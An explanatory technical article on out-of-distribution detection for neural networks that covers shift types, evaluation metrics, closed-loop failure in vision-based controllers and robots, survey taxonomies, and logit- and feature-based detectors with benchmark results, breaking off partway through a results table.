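# Out-of-distribution detection for neural networks, and why per-input uncertainty misses closed-loop failure

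## What out-of-distribution and closed-loop mean

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a neural network learned from. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers might give it a million labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It usually does well on new photographs of the same sort, but on other inputs it can be both wrong and highly confident, so its ordinary output gives the user no warning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, dates the name "OOD detection" to 2017. Most methods give each input a score meant to show whether to trust the network on it.

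Much of the work on out-of-distribution detection has dealt with networks that classify images. But networks also steer cars and move robot arms, where each output changes the next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. If a car drifts slightly to the left, the network must choose the next steering command from a slightly different view.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The training examples are drawn from the training distribution, a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and correct answers y. New data from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). A distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use come from a different p(x, y). There are several kinds of shift because p(x, y) equals both p(x) p(y | x) and p(y) p(x | y), and in either product one factor can change while the other stays the same.

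In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input, p(y | x), does not. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The images are darker, but the correct label for a tree is still "tree". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists mundane causes such as blurred cameras, a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

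Semantic shift means that some inputs belong to none of the training classes. Yang and colleagues imagine a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Every class the network can choose is wrong for a selfie, so the system should reject it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. An unknown category, such as a bicycle, differs from the training data along one axis, and familiar categories at night differ along the other. The two shifts can also occur together, as they would for a bicycle at night.

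Label shift changes how common each label is, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y). Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Concept shift changes how likely each label is for a given input, p(y | x), but not the distribution of inputs, p(x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can arise where classes depend on a frame of reference. For example, a rent that was "expensive" in 1995 may be a bargain now, even if the advertisement is identical.

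Only covariate and semantic shift are visible in a single input. After a label shift, each pedestrian still looks like those in the training set, and it takes many images to notice that there are more of them. After a pure concept shift, the inputs are unchanged, so no score that depends on the input alone can detect it. Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as the mainstream target of detection research, because engineers usually want a network to cope with covariate shift, such as night-time pictures, rather than refuse the input. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, and for game-playing agents, where any departure from the training conditions may be a reason to stop.

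The field has no agreed definition of what makes data OOD, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" as an umbrella term for label shift and concept shift. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, they adopt another sense, a change in how the world responds to actions, such as a change in the grip of a car's tyres. Definitions also differ in whether they compare data with the intended operating conditions or with the training set. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the intended operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it for the network to have learned it.

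### Scores, thresholds and grades

A detector computes a score S(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold c. If S(x) is above c, the system rejects the input and passes it to a person or a fallback; otherwise it accepts the network's answer. A lower threshold catches more odd inputs but raises more false alarms. Some researchers reverse the scale, so that low scores are suspicious. To compare detectors without having to agree on a threshold, researchers mostly use two measures.

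Suppose that ten photographs reach the food classifier, six of food and four selfies, and that the detector scores them as follows:

- food: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70
- selfies: 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the formula. Six food photographs (ID) and four selfies (OOD) make 24 pairs. The selfie at 0.35 outscores four of the food photographs, the one at 0.60 outscores five, and the other two outscore all six. The selfie therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

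FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only six food photographs, the threshold has to accept all of them, since five would be 83%, so it is set at 0.70. The selfies at 0.35 and 0.60 fall below it, so FPR@95 is 50%. This measure depends heavily on the highest-scoring ID inputs. If the last food photograph had scored 0.50 instead of 0.70, AUROC would have risen only to 0.917, but FPR@95 would have halved to 25%.

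Papers define FPR@95 in two ways. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, fixes the share of ID data accepted at 95%, as above. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detectors for graph data, fixes the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% and reports the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. On the toy set, catching all four selfies requires a threshold just under 0.35, which also rejects two of the six food photographs. FPR@95 is therefore 33% under the second definition, compared with 50% under the first.

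*What Information Matters?* also warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms per thousand inputs and at most one true alarm. A high AUROC does not reveal this, because AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are.

### From a pile of images to a loop

The ten photographs form a fixed pile. If the classifier mislabels the third, the fourth stays the same. This is no longer so for a policy, a function (here usually a neural network) that maps observations to actions. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, draw the contrast this way: a classifier's test input typically comes from outside, while a policy helps to generate its own future inputs. One turn of the loop has three steps:

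- observation: oₜ = h(sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and h stands for the sensors
- action: aₜ = π(oₜ), where π is the policy
- next state: sₜ₊₁, drawn from P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the way the world responds

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) study a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. The aircraft's state is its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, a network estimates the distance and heading errors from it, and a short formula converts the estimates into a turn. The turn changes the aircraft's path, which changes what the camera records next.

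A trajectory, or run, is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions from the start of a task to its end. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the taxiing aircraft, these are all positions off the runway, 10 metres or more from the centreline. A run can also fail by not reaching its goal. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases by stating a property of the trajectory and counting any violation as a failure. One of its examples requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Another requires that a vehicle get within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. A closed-loop failure is a run that enters the failure set or misses its goal, whether or not any single output was badly wrong.

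How much a prediction error matters depends on where it happens. Chakraborty and Bansal note that the same error by a fast drone can be far worse near a wall than in an empty hallway. For the aircraft, they ran the policy on images from a grid of about a million states and computed which starting states eventually lead off the runway. They then repeated the calculation for a hypothetical network that estimates the aircraft's position perfectly. The real network failed from more starting states, especially near the runway's edges, where an aircraft facing away from the centre has little of the runway in view and the network's estimates go wrong. But some starting states led off the runway even with perfect position estimates. Network errors did not cause those failures, so the aircraft would still have left the runway even if a detector had correctly accepted every image.

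### Why the inputs of a run are not independent

Most statistical guarantees for learned models assume that test samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and does not depend on the others. Benchmarks that shuffle their images come close to meeting this assumption, but closed-loop runs do not.

The problem arises partly because successive inputs resemble one another. Developers train a car's perception network on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but, as Sinha and colleagues observe, the car will probably meet only one kind of weather on any given trip. Suppose that one trip in ten is rainy, and that the network misreads half of all rainy frames and no dry ones. On shuffled test images, it misreads 5% of frames, scattered thinly through the set. On the road, it makes no errors on nine trips out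 of ten and misreads half the frames on the tenth. These errors don't require an OOD input, since the training set contains plenty of rain. Sinha and colleagues stress that this mismatch between shuffled images and the images from a single trip arises even in nominal conditions.

The policy also shapes the distribution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses d_π for the distribution of states that results from following a policy π. In imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert, the training states come from the expert's distribution, but the network's own actions affect which states it encounters in use. A small mistake can lead to unfamiliar states and so to further mistakes, a problem known as compounding error. The shift can also begin without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe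 a drone that flies slowly and cautiously while gathering data on how other agents move. If it then flies aggressively using models learned from those data, its own flying shifts the distribution and makes the models dangerously inaccurate.

Tests on recorded data leave this out. An open-loop test compares a policy's output with what a human did in a logged situation, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that such a test cannot measure recovery from the policy's own mistakes. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading driving models on turns. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from logged frames, tests only states on or near the path the human driver took. The four models with NAVSIM scores planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. When all six models drove themselves through turns in photorealistic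 simulators, they passed 36% on average, even though the rule was more lenient.

Open-loop results are of some use in predicting closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, and found a rank correlation of 0.90, though it covered only eight methods and some clearly ranked in a different order on the two benchmarks. Such a correlation helps in choosing between planners, but it isn't enough to predict whether the chosen planner will get through a particular junction. In one simulator, Gao and colleagues drove each turn from eight slightly different starts and examined the turns that a model passed from some starts and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, four in five runs were heading within 2° of the runs that passed, and two in five of those went on to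 fail.

A detector attached to a policy produces one score per step (z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on), while each run has one outcome. The scores can warn of failure if failing runs pass through unusual inputs while there is still time to brake. But a run can fail on ordinary inputs without any score standing out, and an unfamiliar bird far from a drone's path may set off an alarm on a run that ends well. When can the score of one input predict how the run will end?

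## How surveys classify the problems and the detectors

Some surveys of out-of-distribution detection classify the tasks, while others classify the detectors by how they compute a score, what access to the network they need, or what threat they address. Nearly all the surveys deal with single inputs, so an engineer learns little from them about whether a score can predict how a run will end.

### Tasks and families of methods

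Yang and colleagues group five tasks under one heading, and handwritten digits show how four of them differ. In anomaly detection, one digit, say 3, counts as normal, and the detector must flag everything else. Novelty detection looks only for new kinds of input, so a detector trained on the digits 0 to 5 might have to flag 6 to 9. In open-set recognition, the system must also name the digits it knows. Outlier detection has no separate training phase, so the detector receives all the images at once, mostly 3s, and picks out the ones that don't belong.

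The fifth task is OOD detection. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues consider it the same problem as open-set recognition, differing mainly in how researchers test it. Researchers testing open-set recognition split one dataset into known and unknown classes and avoid extra training data. For OOD detection, researchers take the unknown inputs from other datasets, such as by showing photographs of house numbers to a network trained on images of animals and vehicles.

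Yang and colleagues also sort the methods into four families. Classification-based methods use the outputs or inner workings of a trained classifier. Density-based methods fit a probability model to the training data. Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. Reconstruction-based methods compress an input, rebuild it and measure the error. The families overlap, and the Mahalanobis distance falls into the first three. It measures how far an input lies from the centre of a class relative to the spread of the data. Researchers compute it from a classifier's features, and under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) model of a class, a larger distance means a lower density.

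Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort methods by what the user may do with the network. Training-driven methods change the training, using either ID data alone or OOD examples as well. Training-agnostic methods start from a finished network. Some of these, called post-hoc, score each test input on its own, while test-time adaptive methods also use other test inputs. Large pretrained models form a separate class, which the survey divides by whether the user supplies only the class names, a few ID examples, or the full set. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* sorts methods by whether the available data include OOD examples, only labelled ID text, or only unlabelled ID text.

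*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* finds that pretrained models such as CLIP, which match images with text, have blurred the boundaries between the five tasks. For such models, Lu and colleagues define "in-distribution" as the classes of the task at hand, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. An image can therefore be OOD even if the pretraining data included thousands like it.

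### Sorting the odd inputs

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, sort the inputs that detectors are supposed to catch. They ask three things about an outlier:

- Is it far from the training data, or could it belong to several classes? Distance goes with epistemic uncertainty (doubt about which model is right, which more data can reduce). Confusion between classes goes with aleatoric uncertainty (noise or ambiguity that more data does not remove).
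- Is it far from all the training data, or only from the class that the network chose?
- Does it depart from the data in a direction in which they vary a lot, or in one in which they hardly vary, so that even a small departure is suspicious?

To show why this matters, Kaur and colleagues trained a classifier on two crescent-shaped classes of points and added three clusters of outliers. "Far" outliers lay away from all the training data, "off-class" outliers lay within its overall spread but away from both classes, and "borderline" outliers lay near the boundary between the classes. They set each detector to accept 95% of ID points and counted the outliers it rejected. The Mahalanobis distance from the training data as a whole missed the off-class and borderline clusters and rejected 39% of the outliers. The classifier's own confidence missed the far cluster instead and rejected 61%. A reconstruction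 method missed the borderline cluster and rejected 81%. A check on whether a point's nearest neighbours shared a label rejected only 15%. All four together rejected 99.55%.

Combining detectors helped less consistently on photographs. When the network was trained on animals and vehicles, a combined detector rejected 85.9% of house-number images, and the Mahalanobis method rejected 72.9%. When the network was trained on house numbers and the outliers came from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the Mahalanobis method alone rejected 99.9% of them, and the combined detector rejected 98.0%.

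### Distributional shift and functional uncertainty

In robotics, Sinha and colleagues separate distributional shift from functional uncertainty. Distributional shift concerns whole populations of data, and therefore quantities measured over them, such as a network's average error. Functional uncertainty concerns which inputs users can trust a particular network on.

Distribution shift and functional uncertainty can each occur without the other. A network may fail on an input that was rare in training even if there has been no shift, and it may still give the right answer after one. Functional uncertainty also depends on what the network is for. Sinha and colleagues suggest that engineers could judge a delivery drone's network by how well the drone lands, instead of by a general measure of prediction error.

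Engineers address distributional shift by training networks to cope with new conditions or adapting them with data from those conditions, whereas they address functional uncertainty by estimating when the network is unreliable. Sinha and colleagues therefore place OOD detectors under functional uncertainty, alongside methods in which a network outputs an estimate of its own confidence. They prefer the term "anomaly detection" because many of these detectors do not explicitly model the training distribution.

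### Monitors and threats

A runtime monitor watches a system while it runs and raises an alarm when it detects a problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the detection mechanisms in these monitors as internal or external. With an internal mechanism, the network itself outputs a measure of how far to trust its answer. An external mechanism is a separate component that reads the network's inputs, inner layers or outputs, or compares its answer with data from another sensor.

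Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, also sort external monitors by whether they read inputs, inner layers or outputs. They then show which groups address errors on in-distribution data, errors on out-of-distribution data, and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool the network. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

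Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, start from the threats instead. An input may violate the intended operating conditions, satisfy them but differ from the training data, or look ordinary and still lead the network to a wrong answer. They call an input of this last kind out of model scope.

Dario and colleagues built a monitor for each threat around a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for a normal approach. The OOD monitor checks four properties of the picture, including its brightness and number of edges. The model-scope monitor compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections. These monitors respond to different faults. When the researchers added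 artificial fog to a picture, for instance, the recorded position stayed the same, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect the change.

### Six methods in six schemes

The table shows where six common methods fit in these schemes. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random units switched off, while an ensemble runs several networks on the same input. In both, disagreement among the outputs indicates uncertainty. An asterisk marks a placement that the survey does not state but that follows from the scheme's rules. A dash means that the scheme has no obvious place for the method.

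| Method | Yang and colleagues: family | Lu and colleagues: access | Kaur and colleagues: outliers missed | Sinha and colleagues: type of functional uncertainty | Ferreira and colleagues: position | Dario and colleagues: threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's top confidence (softmax) | classification | post-hoc | far | predictive uncertainty | external, outputs | out of model scope |
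| Mahalanobis distance | classification, density, distance | post-hoc | off-class, borderline | anomalous input | external, inner layers | out of model scope |
| Nearest neighbours | classification, distance | post-hoc | far, off-class | anomalous input | external, inner layers* | out of model scope |
| Reconstruction error | reconstruction | training-driven | borderline | anomalous input* | external, inputs | OOD* |
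| Monte Carlo dropout | classification | – | – | predictive uncertainty | internal | out of model scope |
| Ensemble | classification | – | – | predictive uncertainty | external, outputs | out of model scope |

One row covers two different methods. The nearest-neighbour detectors in the surveys measure how far an input is from its neighbours, whereas Kaur and colleagues tested whether the neighbours' labels agreed.

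Some disagreements are about where a detector begins and ends. Yang and colleagues group Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles as approximations to Bayesian models. Ferreira and colleagues call dropout internal and ensembles external, while Schotschneider and colleagues classify dropout under outputs. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which are part of the network, from "wrappers" around it. They call the classifier's top confidence a filter, but Ferreira and colleagues count it as external.

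The surveys also define "semantic shift" differently. Yang and colleagues use it to mean new classes. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck. An engineer who reads that a monitor detects semantic shift needs to check which meaning the writer intended.

The most consequential disagreement is over the last column, where five of the six methods move out of OOD detection. Dario and colleagues argue that when a detector uses a network's features or outputs, an alarm could mean that the input is unusual or that the network has misinterpreted it. They think only detectors that use the input alone should count as OOD monitors. That rule is sensible for diagnosing an alarm, but the source of a detector's signal does not determine what it can predict. Ferreira and colleagues point out that researchers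 can use the same test data to evaluate OOD detection or error detection by changing the labels from "OOD or not" to "wrong or not". They add that detectors based on softmax confidence appear to do worse with the second set of labels.

### What is judged and what is asked

Researchers can change the labels again, this time to mark whether the run failed. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour detector against such labels on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. On tasks from training, the Mahalanobis distance reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, and the nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.54. On new tasks, the nearest-neighbour detector did better, with 0.70 against 0.61 for the Mahalanobis distance.

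Engineers can therefore use a detector's scores, with varying success, to predict whether an input is unusual, whether the network's output is wrong, and whether the run will fail. Any one of these can be true without the others. A foggy runway picture may be unusual even though the network finds the runway. On a clear day, the network may miss the runway in one frame, and the aircraft may still land safely.

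"Wrong" also needs a definition when the network does more than choose a class. Dario and colleagues require the predicted box around a runway to overlap the true one by at least 70%, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A detection with 65% overlap counts as an error, though it would pass under the usual 50% threshold.

The other distinction is the unit that one score covers, which can be a single input, a window of successive steps, or the whole run. Yang and colleagues restrict their survey mainly to single points and leave out anomalies that depend on context or on a group of points. Test-time adaptive methods use many inputs but still score each one separately. Hodge and colleagues note that most of the techniques they describe at one stage of development ignore time. Sinha and colleagues come closest to sorting by unit, since they treat single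 decisions, whole episodes and the long cycle of retraining as separate problems.

The unit being scored matters even when the question stays the same. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates a robot's progress on its task and raises an alarm when progress falls behind that of normal runs. The paper reports AUROC separately for individual states and whole episodes. A high episode AUROC means the monitor separates failed runs from successful ones, but it does not show that the alarm comes at the right moment.

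Monitors of run failure also differ in whether they detect a failure under way or predict one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which detects failures as the robot works. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) do both in *ReAP*, where one component recognises failure in the current view and another predicts the consequences of the proposed action before the robot carries it out.

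Combining unit and question gives nine cells:

| One score covers | Is it unusual? | Is the output wrong? | Will the run fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | A picture's brightness lies outside the training range (Dario and colleagues) | The network's internal values differ from those of correct detections (Dario and colleagues) | The current view and proposed action point to failure (Liu and colleagues) |
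| A window | Successive stretches of a time series break the usual pattern (Hodge and colleagues) | A detected object flickers in and out of successive frames (Ferreira and colleagues) | A sequence resembles those before a human driver took over (Ferreira and colleagues) |
| A whole run | Conditions have shifted between one task execution and the next (Sinha and colleagues) | Errors persist through a trip instead of appearing sporadically (Sinha and colleagues) | Progress over an episode falls behind that of normal runs (*Progress Probes $P^2$*) |

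Most of the surveyed detectors belong in the top row, under the first two questions. Predicting run failure is in another column, so a detector's good result in its original cell is not evidence that it will work for that task.

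## Detectors that read a trained classifier

Most OOD detectors for images compute a score from numbers that a trained classifier already produces. The classifier's last hidden layer represents an image as a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. Its output layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Some detectors use the logits, some the features, and some both.

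A suspicious input usually gets a low score from a detector that reads the outputs, but a high one from a detector that measures distances between features.

### Scores from the outputs

The softmax function converts the logits f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each of K classes, into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as birds and trucks. The detector separated CIFAR-10 test pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and the classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93.

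The probability itself is unreliable, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave images of pure noise an average confidence of 91%. The detector still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on that noise because real digits mostly scored higher. It did much worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a network that labels parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles, the AUROC on words from weblogs was 0.61.

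Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to this detector and called the result ODIN. One is a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

pₖ(x; T) = exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

At T = 1, the exponentials make the largest probability depend almost entirely on the strongest competing class. At a high temperature such as 1,000, it is close to

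1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / (K·T)

so the score depends on how far the largest logit stands above the average. Suppose that one input has the logits (5, 0, 0) and another has (8, 4, −6). At T = 1 their largest probabilities are 0.987 and 0.982, so (5, 0, 0) looks slightly more familiar. At T = 1,000 they are 0.3344 and 0.3353, and the order reverses. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies found that ODIN works mainly because the temperature brings the score back towards the logits, and this led researchers to score the logits directly.

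ODIN also nudges the picture before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

Here p_max is the largest probability, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise p_max. ODIN moves every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in that direction and runs the classifier again. This tends to raise the scores of familiar pictures more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

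In 2017, ODIN reduced FPR@95 from 34.7% with plain softmax to 4.3% for a DenseNet, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on patches cropped from TinyImageNet photographs. For a Wide ResNet, another type, the reduction was from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each set of unfamiliar pictures using 1,000 pictures from that set. Engineers who don't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't do this, although the paper reports that the choice of tuning pictures made little difference.

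A temperature cannot recover a change that raises all the logits equally, as three sets of logits show:

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (8, 5, 4) | 0.936 | 8 | 8.07 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0.333 | 4 | 5.10 |

Softmax gives the logits (4, 1, 0) and (8, 5, 4) identical probabilities, because adding 4 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. The network responded much more strongly to the second input, however, and the maximum-logit detector keeps this information by using the largest logit as its score.

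The energy score keeps it too, and takes account of every class. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input, at a temperature of 1, as

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

and use −E(x), the log-sum-exp of the logits, as the score. The logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus this log-sum-exp. Familiar inputs tend to have high values of both, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

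On six sets of unfamiliar pictures, the energy score cut the average FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks inputs overall, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on pictures of textures AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The gain was therefore mostly at the 95% threshold.

Unlike the softmax score, the energy score can rate an input as familiar even when the classifier gives every class the same probability. For example, it rates an input with logits (4, 4, 4) as more familiar than one with logits (4, 1, 0). The theory behind the score is also incomplete. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so training does not directly fix the overall level that the energy measures. Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that training still raises the negative energy of familiar inputs, because it pushes up the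 logit of the right class, which dominates the sum in the energy score. Their argument does not guarantee that the negative energy of unfamiliar inputs stays low.

### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis detector looks one layer earlier. It assumes that the features φ(x) of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Engineers run the labelled training set through the network once and compute the mean μ of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, give the distance from an input to class c as

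d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Suppose the nearest mean is (0, 0) and there are two features that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) has a distance of 3²/4 = 2.25, and (0, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but the detector puts it farther away because familiar inputs hardly vary in that direction.

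Results depend heavily on which layer supplies the features. An ensemble version of the detector combines several layers, using weights learned from example OOD data. It reached an average AUROC of 0.984 on the medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD but only 0.544 on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues found that the best weights changed with the OOD data used to set them. The weights differed even between two sets of unfamiliar photographs used with the same ImageNet classifier. Among the variants that use a single layer, Mahalanobis++ first scales every feature vector to the same length, and relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set.

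A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training pictures and measures the distance from a new input's features to their k-th closest stored neighbour. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If the features of a class form a ring, the class mean lies in the empty middle, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag an input there, because no training example is close.

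A detector that stores the training pictures' features needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier, but it needs a lot of memory. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features in its last inner layer, so storing them for ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures takes about 2.5 billion numbers. A Mahalanobis detector stores only means and a covariance matrix, which take about 6 million. Stored features can also expose information about the training pictures to an attacker.

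ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and outputs. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them, the residual r(x). It then scales the length of the residual to match the logits and subtracts the log-sum-exp:

ViM(x) = α‖r(x)‖ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

A high value suggests that the input is out of distribution. It can come from features that point in an unfamiliar direction, from low logits, or from both. With logits of (8, 5, 4) and α = 1, a residual of length 1 gives a value of −7.07 and one of length 6 gives −2.07, even though the two inputs have the same energy.

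Activation shaping changes the features before the output layer uses them. ReAct clips unusually large values so a few extreme features cannot produce a confident answer on their own. ASH removes many of the smaller values and rescales the rest. Engineers usually compute the energy score after either step. Both methods affect only the detector's calculation and leave the network's weights unchanged.

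### Training with outliers

All the detectors so far work with a finished classifier. Outlier exposure changes its training by adding pictures that belong to none of the classes. For each outlier, in the words of *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it "forces the uniform softmax distribution", meaning equal probabilities for all classes. The loss has two parts:

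L = average over training data of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)]

The left term falls as the probability of the correct class y rises. The right term, for outliers, is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, and λ sets its weight. For an outlier with logits of (4, 1, 0), the outlier term is 2.40, and training pushes it towards its minimum of log 3, or 1.10. After training, the detector can use the largest softmax probability as its score.

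Liu, Owens and colleagues replaced the outlier term with one that penalises familiar inputs whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. The average FPR@95 of their CIFAR-10 classifier was 33% with the energy score and no outliers, 8.5% with outlier exposure, and 3.3% with the energy version. Both methods that used outliers drew them from a large collection of web images.

These gains depend on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that a perfectly trained energy detector of this kind ranks inputs in the same order as a binary classifier trained to separate the training data from the supplied outliers. The result does not cover inputs that resemble neither group.

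The methods also differ in what they require and in which OOD inputs they are likely to detect. The remarks on compute draw partly on timings in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares OOD detectors under the same rules.

| Method | What it needs besides the classifier | Cost for each input | What it is built to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | nothing | almost none | inputs that leave the classifier undecided |
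| Maximum logit, energy | nothing | almost none | inputs with weak logits for every class |
| ODIN | sample OOD inputs to tune T and ε | one backward pass and a second forward pass | inputs whose confidence rises little after the nudge |
| Mahalanobis | labelled training data | one distance per class | features far from every class mean |
| Nearest neighbours | stored training features | a search through them | features with few training examples nearby |
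| ViM | training features | one projection | features in unfamiliar directions, or weak logits |
| ReAct, ASH | a clipping or pruning level | small for ReAct, larger for ASH | inputs whose confidence comes from abnormal features |
| Outlier exposure | outlier data and extra training | almost none | inputs like the supplied outliers |

### Rankings on OpenOOD

For a long time, researchers tested their detectors on different datasets, and some tuned them on the test data. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on shared datasets. The unfamiliar pictures used for tuning came from different classes than those in the tests. The researchers also left out resized pictures from ODIN's original tests, because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect.

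The benchmark separates near-OOD pictures, which are hard to distinguish from familiar ones, from easier far-OOD pictures. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near-OOD pictures show other everyday objects, while far-OOD pictures include digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200. These are the AUROCs for the methods described above:

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
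|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.829 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
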